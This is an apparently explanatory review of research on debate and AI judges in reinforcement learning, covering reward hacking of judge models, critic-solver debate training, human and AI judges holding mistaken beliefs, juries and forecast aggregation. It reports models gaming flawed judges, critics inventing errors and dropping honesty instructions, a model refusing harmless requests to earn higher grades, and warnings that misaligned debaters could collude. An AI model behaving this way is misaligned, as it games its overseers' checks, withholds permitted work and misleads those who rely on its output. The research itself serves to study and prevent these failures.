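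A judge's test accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model would exploit it. On hard problems, the model exploited a judge with 97.9 percent accuracy in all three runs, but a judge with 93.3 percent accuracy in only one. In the two runs where Lyu and colleagues blocked the flaw that the model had exploited first, the model exploited another flaw instead, starting only 10 or 20 steps later than it had with the first.

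All of the exploitation happened on hard problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the judge approves only one of the eight, that answer is reinforced seven times as strongly as each approved answer in a group where the judge approves seven. Training therefore reinforces a trick especially strongly when it works on problems where honest attempts fail.

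Developers may not notice reward hacking, because they see only the judge's score. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) made the problem visible in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a known bias to a judge, such as a bonus for answers containing self-praise. In six of eight runs, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it stalled or fell. On a test of health questions, ordinary training raised a small model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

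### A solver and a critic before a fixed judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic can prevent this. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Arnesen and colleagues had already trained debaters on story questions, but they assigned the debaters' answers, so they could measure only whether the judge improved. In the DeepMind study, the solver chooses its own answer, and the main question is whether its answers improve.

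The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students. The team trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and used a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge, which stayed the same throughout. The judge could solve about 67 percent of the problems on its own. The trained model solved slightly fewer at first but soon overtook the judge.

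The same model acts as both solver and critic, so training improves both at once. Each reasons in private, and the judge sees only the finished solution and critique. The solver's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If a critique cuts the favorable votes from six of eight to three, the solver's reward falls from 0.75 to 0.375 and the critic's rises from 0.25 to 0.625.

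As in the 2018 proposal, only the solver's answer matters after training. In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a "highly motivated defense attorney", who argues a case whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as the solver learns to write correct solutions that withstand attack.

For comparison, the team also trained the model with the judge but no critic, and with the true answers in place of the judge.

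| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Accuracy falls |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stays near its peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy stays near its peak |

The critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The gain is only about 2 points, based on four runs with a critic and three without. The statistical analysis treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

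The more important result is that, without a critic, the reward kept rising after the peak while accuracy fell. On a task with no answer key, developers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they could stop at 72.6 percent only by luck. Training with a critic would leave them with a good model even if they stopped late.

The team tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth and −1 if every verdict is wrong. A judge that approves 70 of 75 right solutions and rejects 15 of 25 wrong ones scores 0.58. If the solver then learns to get all the right solutions and 20 of the wrong ones approved, the coefficient drops to 0.40, although the judge is still right 80 percent of the time. The coefficient fell steadily in the runs without a critic and stayed stable for much longer in the runs with one.

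Without a critic, the solver learned to surround its solutions with persuasive commentary. One such habit appeared in about 90 percent of its answers by 30 percent of the way through training. The judge's written assessments meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver didn't develop these habits, though it still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

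Such tricks also carry over easily to new problems. When the reward was based on true answers, a model earned much less on new problems than on its training problems, and the gap widened when the team used only a fifth of the data. The gap was much smaller when the reward came from the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a mathematical skill helps with particular problems, while a weakness in the judge may be useful on all of them. If so, even a few problems that reward a trick could teach a model to use it on every problem.

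Two simpler remedies did worse than the judge alone. When the judge saw two solutions and picked the better one, the solver learned to exploit the judge faster. Requiring solutions in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper.

### Weaker judges and dishonest players

The team then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the solver quickly learned to exploit this judge. A critique slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the solver reply to the critique slowed it further. With both, accuracy was nearly as high as it had been with the normal judge and a critique alone. Adding the solver's reply did not help the normal judge.

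The solver's rebuttal helped even though the debates were poor. The critic often invented errors, and the solver answered with emphatic language and accusations. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics after seeing both sides than after seeing only the critique.

In another set of runs, the solver was instructed to give a wrong answer. At first it obeyed, sometimes admitting in its solution that it was doing so. During training it learned to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the usual level. In one version with the weakened judge, the critic was also instructed to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. The solver still reached about its usual accuracy, but the critic kept inventing errors and the judge made more mistakes.

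The reward could also override instructions to be honest. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions and object only to errors that mattered. Early in training they often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end they rarely did, and they behaved like critics told to attack.

Kenton and colleagues call these instructions a mild stress test, because a model that had acquired a dishonest aim through training might be harder to correct. Debate also depends on both players trying to win. In their post, they warn that already misaligned models could easily collude to fool the judge. They hope to avoid this by starting with models that don't collude and training them to compete.

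Another experiment shows why a good critic may not be enough. The team kept the solver fixed and trained the critic with the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Elasky and colleagues had found that a critic helps with code and logic if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Here the critic had or could acquire that ability, but had trouble using it to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely.

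Part of the difficulty may be that the judge has to rule on the final answer, not on the reasoning. If the critic shows that a step is unjustified, the answer may still be right, and the judge may have to solve the problem to find out. In the theory of debate, by contrast, the judge only has to check one disputed step.

### Critics that exploit the judge

All of these runs limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. In early trials without a limit, critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The judge evidently treated length as a sign of substance. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge by default unless something restrains them.

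Under the word limit, the critic pointed out real gaps, but it still reviewed dishonestly, quibbling over the wording of problems and demanding that the judge reject the solution. With a 150-word limit, it became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, though the solver's accuracy held steady. A tight limit may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error. Fifty words are enough to name an input on which a program fails, but hardly enough to explain why a long proof rests on a hidden assumption.

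The critic also has an advantage because it reads the solution before writing its attack, while the solver has to prepare for every attack in advance. This makes the training cautious, since the solver wins only if its solution is convincing from the start, but it also lets a dishonest critic speak last.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and co-authors (2026), which also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics. With a weak judge, the solver became more accurate than one trained without a critic, but less accurate than one trained on true answers. However, the critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. These results come from a single run of each version, so the ranking of the methods is tentative.

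A solver can improve while its judge gets worse if training compares several solutions to the same problem, because only the differences between their rewards matter. Suppose the judge gives a right solution six of eight votes and a wrong one two of eight, and a hostile critic reduces these to three and one. The right solution still gets a higher reward, so the solver still learns to prefer it. If the critic becomes so persuasive that neither solution gets any votes, the rewards are equal and the solver has nothing to learn from. This may partly explain why accuracy rose in one experiment and collapsed in DeepMind's trials without a word limit.

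Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes mainly to task difficulty. The model in the other experiment, Qwen3-30B, could already solve most of the problems and judge most of the solutions. They think this is why its developers restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens, which left it room to improve but also made it artificially weak. DeepMind's model worked on harder problems with full use of its reasoning, and had much to learn in both roles.

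That explanation is plausible, but the word limit could matter just as much. The other experiment allowed 768 tokens per speech, several times DeepMind's longest limit, and DeepMind's critic took over when it could write freely. Nobody has run the two set-ups with the same limit. DeepMind succeeded, whereas Guan and Hou reported a failure with prover-estimator debate, but they used a far smaller model and a more complicated game.

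### Selecting answers instead of training

Because training runs are expensive and hard to interpret, Gould and co-authors (2026), writing for the research group Arcadia Alignment, looked for a cheaper way to compare forms of debate. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and had a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, act as judge. They imitated training by picking the judge's favorite from a random sample of solutions, with a larger sample standing in for more training. They imitated a trained critic in the same way, by picking the most damaging critique from a random sample. The model's answers still cost about $500 per question.

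The main experiment covered 28 questions that the model usually failed. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's verdict alone raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy, as it had in training. On grid puzzles, the same method raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic reduced exploitation of the judge on programming problems and on proofs in the formal language Lean. Adding a rebuttal improved results further on the programs and puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs, where giving the solver more time to think worked better.

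Choosing the most damaging critique helped barely more than using an ordinary one. As a possible explanation, a later comment on the post reports that averaging the judge's scores over many critiques greatly improved accuracy by smoothing out the judge's erratic reactions.

Those reactions can be erratic, as one of the programming problems shows. In its simplest case with two branches, a walker starts at the middle of three points in a row and steps to a random neighbor until it has visited both ends. This takes five steps on average, one to reach the first end and four more to reach the other. The proposed program gives six. One critique wrongly gave the answer as six and called the program right in this case, and the judge put the program's chance of being correct at 59 percent. Another critique wrongly gave the answer as four and called the program wrong, and the judge's estimate fell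 to zero. That verdict was right, but the judge should have rejected the calculation behind it.

If an ordinary critic is enough, developers may not need to train one. But in DeepMind's early trials, a fixed critic did no better than no critic, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. Both findings may be right, because a fixed critic and a fixed judge are still a fixed source of reward, and a solver in a long training run has time to learn what gets past both. A test that picks the best of 10 or 20 existing solutions can't reveal a trick that the model has yet to learn, or one that earns reward across thousands of problems. Arcadia Alignment therefore holds that a form of debate has to pass this test, but that passing is not sufficient. The test's sample was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from a better critic.

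### Tasks without an answer key

Developers need a judge mainly for work that they can't score automatically. Even in programming, tests don't show whether code will be easy to maintain. Kenton and colleagues also worry that a model rewarded for cheating on such work may learn a general disregard for what its users intend. They plan to try debate on these tasks, and suggest measuring the results by training with a small judge and treating the verdicts of a more powerful judge, not used in training, as the truth.

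An earlier experiment without a critic shows how this could go wrong. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used as their standard gpt-oss-120b, which scored answers to all kinds of requests on a scale from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict these scores and then served as judges during training, and gpt-oss-120b graded the outcome.

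Some of the judges gave a score without reasoning first. The largest of them agreed closely with gpt-oss-120b in a fixed test (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). But every model trained on such judges eventually exploited them, though this took longer with larger judges. The judges' scores rose, in most cases to the maximum, while those from gpt-oss-120b fell.

Judges that reasoned before scoring did not solve the problem, although the models they trained got higher and higher scores from gpt-oss-120b as well. When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the most successful model, a Llama with 8 billion parameters, refused harmless requests and added text that made the refusal look like the proper response. Warning gpt-oss-120b about this pattern in its instructions didn't help. The same trick worked on GPT-4.1, the grader for a public test of creative writing, where the small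 model scored 89.6 percent and Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2 percent.

The powerful judge, gpt-oss-120b, failed as a check partly because the judges used in training had learned to reason by imitating it, so answers that fooled them were likely to fool it too. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that imitation, the models still learned to exploit them, but gpt-oss-120b gave the resulting answers low scores, which exposed the problem. A stronger judge is therefore a better check if it played no part in training the weaker one, and even then someone should read a sample of the answers.

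A critic could easily have pointed out that a requested essay was missing, but subtler failures would be harder to expose. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound arguments from plausible ones when a question has no objective answer. A critic rewarded only for rejections also has an equal incentive to report real and invented faults.

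## Judges who start with a mistaken belief

Judges who haven't read a story have no prior opinion about it, but on many important questions people already have one, and it may be wrong. If it is, a debate has to change the judge's mind as well as inform the judge.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with claims about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and half were skeptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

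Each judge read a claim, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones, and called it true or false. Then either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, assigned a side at random, argued for three rounds. The models could cite web pages, including misinformation that supported the false side, and the judge could question them before answering again. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the arguments.

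| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Skeptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |

Debate raised both groups' accuracy by 7 points, while consultancy made the mainstream judges less accurate. They trusted the consultant too much, and were right 86 percent of the time when it defended the truth but only 29 percent when it didn't. Skeptics were right 82 and 47 percent of the time, and their final difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy was small enough to be due to chance.

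The two groups started out almost equally accurate, so the skeptics' general views had done little to reduce their accuracy on these particular claims. Judges who were at least 70 percent confident in a wrong answer provide a better test of debate. Debate corrected a third of them and consultancy corrected 42 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. But debate misled fewer people. Among judges who were at least that confident in a right answer, 13 percent abandoned it after a debate and 27 percent after a consultancy.

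The comparison may exaggerate debate's lead over consultancy, because the debates had better and more practiced judges. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The difference in judges doesn't explain the 7-point gain, which is measured against the judges' own first answers.

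Debate also made the judges' confidence more accurate. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy.

### Ten unfamiliar topics

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026), shows each person only one debate or consultancy, which avoids the problem of practiced judges. It covers ten scientific and technical achievements that most people know little about, such as controlled nuclear fusion, images of black holes and molecules that are mirror images of natural ones.

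Each topic has a true and a false general statement, plus ten pairs of specific statements. In one topic, the general question is whether anyone has built aircraft that can fly faster than sound. One specific question is what the United States did about supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true answer is that it banned such flights, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research and gave up. People who think supersonic aircraft never existed will find the false answer more natural.

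The researchers sorted judges by their answer to the general question, then asked them the specific question before and after the debate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Each copy had to stay consistent with the general view behind its statement. In the supersonic debate, one debater cited Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976. The other replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist.

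The table shows the percentage of right answers to the specific question before and after. In the last row, the second question was about a different claim on the same topic, such as whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial or a test flight.

| Format | People | Everyone | Correct general belief | Mistaken general belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3 → 48.8 | 60.4 → 58.3 | 37.5 → 34.4 |
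| Debate | 92 | 41.3 → 57.6 | 61.7 → 70.2 | 20.0 → 44.4 |
| Debate, then a related claim | 89 | 50.6 → 58.4 | 73.2 → 70.7 | 31.3 → 47.9 |

Of the 92 people who saw a debate and answered the same question again, 19 switched to the right answer and 4 to the wrong one. Of the 80 who had a consultant, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. As with the COVID-19 claims, a single consultant corrected about as many people as two opposing debaters did, but misled far more.

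The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate. The people in that condition happened to start about 10 points below those in the consultancy condition, and their final lead of 9 points could be due to chance. Two other groups, 232 people in total, read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others. They gained 11.0 and 3.8 points from the debate. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose about 10 points, from 48.5 to 58.6 percent.

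Judges with a mistaken general belief went from 28 to 44 percent correct, so most were still wrong after the debate. Some of that rise could come from judges guessing at random the second time, which moves any group toward 50 percent. But guessing can't explain why judges with a correct belief also improved, from 65 to 70 percent.

It is less clear whether a debate on one claim helps with related ones. The 58.4 percent in the last row is close to the 57.6 percent for the debated claim, but it comes from too small a sample to distinguish from guessing.

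The choice of topics may also have made the debates easier to judge. In all ten, the true general statement is that people have achieved or confirmed something, and the false one is that they haven't. The honest debater can therefore name an example like Concorde, which the dishonest one has to explain away. The experiment doesn't cover the reverse case, such as a rumored cure that doesn't work, where the honest debater would be in the harder position.

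### How far to trust a confident judge

If judges know when they are likely to be wrong, developers can discard their doubtful verdicts. Human judges' confidence after reading a debate was somewhat useful for this. In one pool, 61.3 percent of all verdicts were right, compared with 75.0 percent of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but only 28 percent of verdicts met that threshold. Confidence was a much better guide in the story experiments by Khan and colleagues, where human judges could rely on verified quotations. The judges in this experiment had only the debaters' unverified claims.

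Consultancy raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73, a larger increase than debate produced, but it didn't improve their accuracy. A developer who collected verdicts through consultancy would therefore have more confident judges without getting better feedback from them.

People who were unsure before the debate gained 4 to 5 points more than those who were confident, but this difference too could be chance.

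### AI judges had more to lose

Carro and colleagues also had eight AI models judge the debates. The table shows the models' accuracy before and after each debate. For the last two columns, the researchers instructed the judge to hold a correct or a mistaken general belief.

| Judge | No instructed belief | Correct belief | Mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 99.0 → 100 | 6.1 → 7.6 |
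| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 97.0 → 100 | 3.5 → 20.2 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.9 | 89.9 → 95.0 | 17.7 → 26.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 79.0 | 91.4 → 93.4 | 13.1 → 8.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 → 90.4 | 86.4 → 99.5 | 16.7 → 5.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4 → 62.8 | 81.0 → 70.0 | 25.2 → 32.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 → 47.5 | 77.0 → 62.0 | 11.3 → 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2 → 58.6 | 81.5 → 74.1 | 44.7 → 13.5 |

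Without an instructed belief, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's 6-point loss is suggestive but not conclusive. It also lost 8 points with a consultant, and its final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two formats.

The title's contrast between people and models is partly due to their different starting accuracies. The 324 people were right about half of the time before the debate. They corrected 35 percent of their wrong answers and gave up 16 percent of their right ones, which raises accuracy when right and wrong answers are about equally common. If a judge that started at 85 percent changed its answers at the same rates, its accuracy would fall to about 77 percent, close to the 79 percent that Claude Sonnet 4 reached. The comparison is rough because the questions a strong model gets wrong are probably harder than those most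 people get wrong.

Some of the models were better judges than the people. GPT-5.2 corrected 13 of its 30 wrong answers and gave up only 2 of its 168 right ones. Gemini 3 Flash corrected 6 of 14 and gave up none.

The small models had a different problem, which was a tendency to side with whoever argued first. Carro and colleagues showed each debate in both orders. Llama was right 83 percent of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42 percent when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 68 and 27 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such bias. Averaging over both orders, as in the table, cancels out the advantage to either side, but accuracy still suffers when a judge decides by order instead of by the arguments.

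Debate may also have given the stronger judges little new information, as Elasky and colleagues had found with some judges of code. The facts in this experiment were probably in every model's training data, and Carro and colleagues didn't measure how often Opus 4.5 could answer correctly on its own.

### An instructed belief is not a held one

Since the models already knew most of the answers, the researchers had to give them mistaken beliefs. They did this mainly by stating the belief in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and telling the judge to "respond authentically from this perspective". In a further prompt, they told the judge to rely only on this belief and the debate, not on its general knowledge, and to change its view if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

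These instructions conflict, and models handled the conflict differently. After a debate, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 moved further toward whichever belief they had been given, so debate helped them when the belief was right and harmed them when it was wrong. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved in both cases. Averaging the two cases would be misleading because half of the judges were told to start with the wrong belief, so the average stays near 50 percent almost regardless of the debate.

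The researchers also tried changing the judge's internal activity in the three small models. They had each model answer questions as various characters, such as an astronomer or someone with a fear of flying. The difference between the model's activity as a character and as its usual assistant persona gave them a direction for that character. While the model was judging, a program kept its activity from falling below a set level in that direction. This method alone produced the intended answer 58 percent of the time, compared with 76 to 79 percent for methods that included the instruction.

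Other research suggests that beliefs from a prompt are shallow. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They used either a persuasive prompt or training on 40,000 generated documents that treated the fact as true. Both versions of the model usually applied the fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven.

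Claude Sonnet 4 then argued against the fact for four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the fact, while the trained models mostly kept it and argued back. The trained models were less steadfast when the fact contradicted basic knowledge, as with the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

Role-play is shallow in the same way. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have believed that an invisible aether carries light. They used a probe, a simple classifier that separates true statements from false ones based on the model's internal activity. Prompting a model to play a character, or training it on 300 answers in character, changed what it said but hardly changed how the probe classified the statements. When challenged, a Llama model with this training defended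 the false beliefs of the character's time in 14 percent of cases and the true ones in 65 percent. With more intensive character training, it defended the false beliefs in 62 percent of cases, and the probe's readings shifted somewhat. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may detect how plausible a statement sounds instead of what the model believes.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single hidden quantity, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict a model's responses to new prompts. The quantity was useful for highly capable models. It therefore makes sense to ask what a capable model believes, but one line in a prompt may not change that belief.

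Most of the judges' mistaken beliefs survived the debate experiment, but this may not contradict the finding that models give up prompted beliefs when challenged. The judges were instructed to set aside what they knew, and one of the two debaters always argued for the belief the judges had been given. Carro and colleagues concede that some of their results may reflect how models weigh instructions rather than how they revise beliefs.

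People's mistaken beliefs were also weaker than the ones models were instructed to hold. People's specific answers matched their general belief 67 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for the models. Before the debate, people with a mistaken belief gave their answers an average confidence of about 61 out of 100, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave 83. The experiment therefore can't show whether people or models would be less likely to give up an equally firm belief.

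Rahman and colleagues used a milder instruction. They gave GPT-4o each human judge's age, politics, religion and COVID-19 opinions and asked it to judge as that person. GPT-4o was right after 78.5 percent of debates with these personas and 69.8 percent without them, while the people themselves were right after 70.1 percent. Taking on a skeptic's opinions evidently didn't remove GPT-4o's knowledge of the subject, so these personas are poor substitutes for real skeptics.

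### Voting and talking among human judges

Several judges might correct one another's mistakes. Voudouris, Witte and Akata had suggested diverse juries as a defense against debaters who exploit a judge's weaknesses, and Carro and colleagues tested panels of people and panels of models.

The researchers formed the human voting panels after the fact, by grouping people who had read the same debate into 72 sets of three. The majority was right in 43.1 percent of the panels before the debate and 62.5 percent afterward. When each vote counted in proportion to the judge's confidence, the figures were 45.8 and 65.3 percent. After the debate, the weighted vote was right in two more panels than the simple majority vote.

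Majority voting tends to amplify the effect of debate on individual judges' accuracy. If three independent judges are each right 46 percent of the time, their majority is right 44 percent of the time. If a debate raises each judge's accuracy to 60 percent, a gain of 14 points, the majority's accuracy rises to 65 percent, a gain of 21 points. Final accuracy matters more to a developer than the size of the gain, and after the debate the majority is only modestly more accurate than a single judge, at three times the cost.

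Talking after the debate made people more confident but not clearly more accurate. In one condition, 127 people discussed the debate in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes with a neutral coordinator. The number who were right went from 80 to 79, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another, each of 105 people exchanged messages with two AI models that took opposite sides. The number who were right rose from 57 to 60, which could be chance, and confidence rose again.

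### Panels of AI judges

The AI panels had three or seven judges. In most panels, every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, and the researchers gave a bare majority (two of three or four of seven) either the correct belief or the mistaken one. When three copies voted after a debate, their accuracy was 53.8 percent, or 55.3 percent with votes weighted by confidence. Neither was a significant improvement on the vote before the debate. Weighting by confidence is risky here because judges with a mistaken belief were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

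Forcing three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. Nearly all of the drop came from panels where most judges had the correct belief, whose accuracy fell from 92.6 to 81.9 percent. However, 4.1 percent of the panels never agreed, and Carro and colleagues count those as wrong. That could account for most of the 5-point drop, so forced consensus may have lowered accuracy mainly because panels deadlocked, not because they agreed on falsehoods.

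Requiring consensus also increased conformity. Judges in the minority switched sides 54 percent of the time when the panel had to agree and 25 percent when it didn't. Mansuri and colleagues argue that conformity can lead even a group with a correct majority to a wrong consensus.

In panels that didn't have to agree, the researchers counted how often minority judges changed their answer.

| Panel | Right minority gave way | Wrong minority gave way |
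|---|---|---|
| 3 identical models | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 identical models | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 diverse models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 diverse models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of identical models, the minority gave way more often when it was right than when it was wrong, even though its members were more confident on average when right. The reverse was true in panels of diverse models. The gap within identical panels could be due to chance, and the difference between identical and diverse panels is statistically clear only for panels of seven. In panels of that size, discussion raised the accuracy of diverse panels from 58.3 to 64.3 percent, while the accuracy of identical panels fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent.

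Diversity may be only part of the explanation. The diverse panels used five models and also gave each judge a demographic persona, so either the mix of models or the personas could have made the difference. Judges in these panels also adopted their instructed beliefs less fully. A judge that only partly adopted a mistaken belief would have been easier to correct, whoever else was on the panel.

AI panels also have a mixed record on ordinary verdicts, where nobody has told the judges to believe anything. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models shared so many errors that they were worth about two independent votes. On one test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent. On a similar test, the best member beat the panel.

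Discussion didn't help the small judges in *SLMJury* either. The best discussion scored 87.04 percent, compared with 87.81 percent for the same model judging alone. The best discussion between different models scored 3.29 points below its strongest member.

*Reasoning Jury* (2026) had more success with a more controlled format for checking individual steps of an argument. The models first judge alone. A moderator then decides who speaks, and another component checks whether each contribution has a basis before accepting it. This deliberation mostly beat a majority vote. When a claim breaks down into steps that the judges can check, they can discuss those steps as well as whose general view is right.

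### What this says about lying

In the identical panels, wrong views seemed at least as persuasive as right ones. Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the 2018 premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

That evidence is weak. The gap could be chance, and the premise concerns debaters who compete to win, with one exposing the other's falsehoods. The panel members were judges told to hold a belief, and those given the mistaken one may have followed the instruction more firmly. Still, the panels suggest that when identical models confer, being right does not clearly protect the minority from the majority.

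The debates are a more direct test, because the same model argued both sides with the same number of words. Of the 324 people, 58 switched to the true statement and 25 to the false one. This supports the premise for human judges, at least on these topics. The small models, however, mostly favored whichever side came first.

The honest debater's advantage, where it had one, may have come from believing its position rather than from the position being true. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), an earlier study from the same group, used subjective questions, on which neither side is lying. Models were more persuasive when they defended what they already believed, although their arguments for the opposite view were rated higher in quality more often when the two were compared. If belief explains the advantage, a sincerely mistaken debater would have it too. The debates about supersonic flight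 and black holes don't show which explanation is right, because Opus 4.5 presumably believed the true statements.

In the same study, models that could choose their side tended to pick the one that suited the judge's known views over the one they believed. Letting debaters choose avoids assigning anyone a false position, but debaters who know that the judge is mistaken may both prefer to defend the mistake.

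## Forecasts, estimates and matters of opinion

Most of the experiments so far have used questions that already had an answer key when the models began to argue. Forecasts can't be checked until the outcome is known, and there is never an answer key for matters of opinion.

### How to score a probability

A forecaster usually states a probability instead of a plain yes or no. Researchers can score it with the Brier score, the squared-error measure that Rahman and colleagues applied to their judges' confidence, or with log loss:

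log loss = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

Researchers also average log loss over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50 percent gets a log loss of 0.69. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who gives a 10 percent chance to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.81 and a log loss of 2.3. At 1 percent, the scores are 0.98 and 4.6. Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe.

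*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the betting site Polymarket. Three copies of one model forecast the same event, which in the end didn't happen. The copies shared some documents, and each also had some that the others couldn't see. They then read one another's arguments and the documents those arguments cited, and forecast again.

| | Forecasts | Average | Brier score | Log loss |
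|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 68%, 72%, 22% | 54% | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| After discussion | 28%, 24%, 23% | 25% | 0.06 | 0.29 |

The copy that started at 22 percent had read the evidence correctly and persuaded the other two. When all three copies read the same set of documents, they relied on the same misleading document and ended with a Brier score of 0.46, which corresponds to a forecast of about 68 percent.

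A simple identity explains what a group gains by averaging its forecasts:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from the average

Before the discussion, this comes to 0.343 − 0.051 = 0.292. The second term is the benefit of disagreement, which discussion usually shrinks because the forecasts move closer together. Discussion helps only if it reduces the members' average error by more than it reduces this benefit. Here the average error fell from 0.343 to 0.063, a drop of 0.280, which is much larger than the 0.051 benefit of disagreement.

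Disagreement has no value in itself, though. Adding random noise to every forecast would increase the second term but increase the first by more. Douven (2026) therefore defines diversity in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* as weakly correlated errors, not as a wide spread of estimates.

### Three models and 202 forecasts

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested whether discussion improves forecasts by some of the strongest models of the time, using 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters. Each group consisted of either GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, or three copies of one of them. Each model made a forecast, read all three forecasts and the reasons for them, and then made another. The group's forecast was the median of the three.

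The researchers also prepared three short pieces of background information for each question, taken from comments on Metaculus. Either every model received all three pieces or each received a different one. The last column of the table gives the probability that chance alone would produce a change at least this large.

| Group | Background information | Log loss before | Log loss after | Probability by chance |
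|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | All three pieces each | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Different models | One piece each | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model | All three pieces each | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model | One piece each | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Discussion lowered the log loss of the mixed groups by 0.020 to 0.022, or about 4 percent. In the first row, this means the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the actual outcome rose from 60.6 to 61.8 percent. The copies did not improve and may have become slightly worse.

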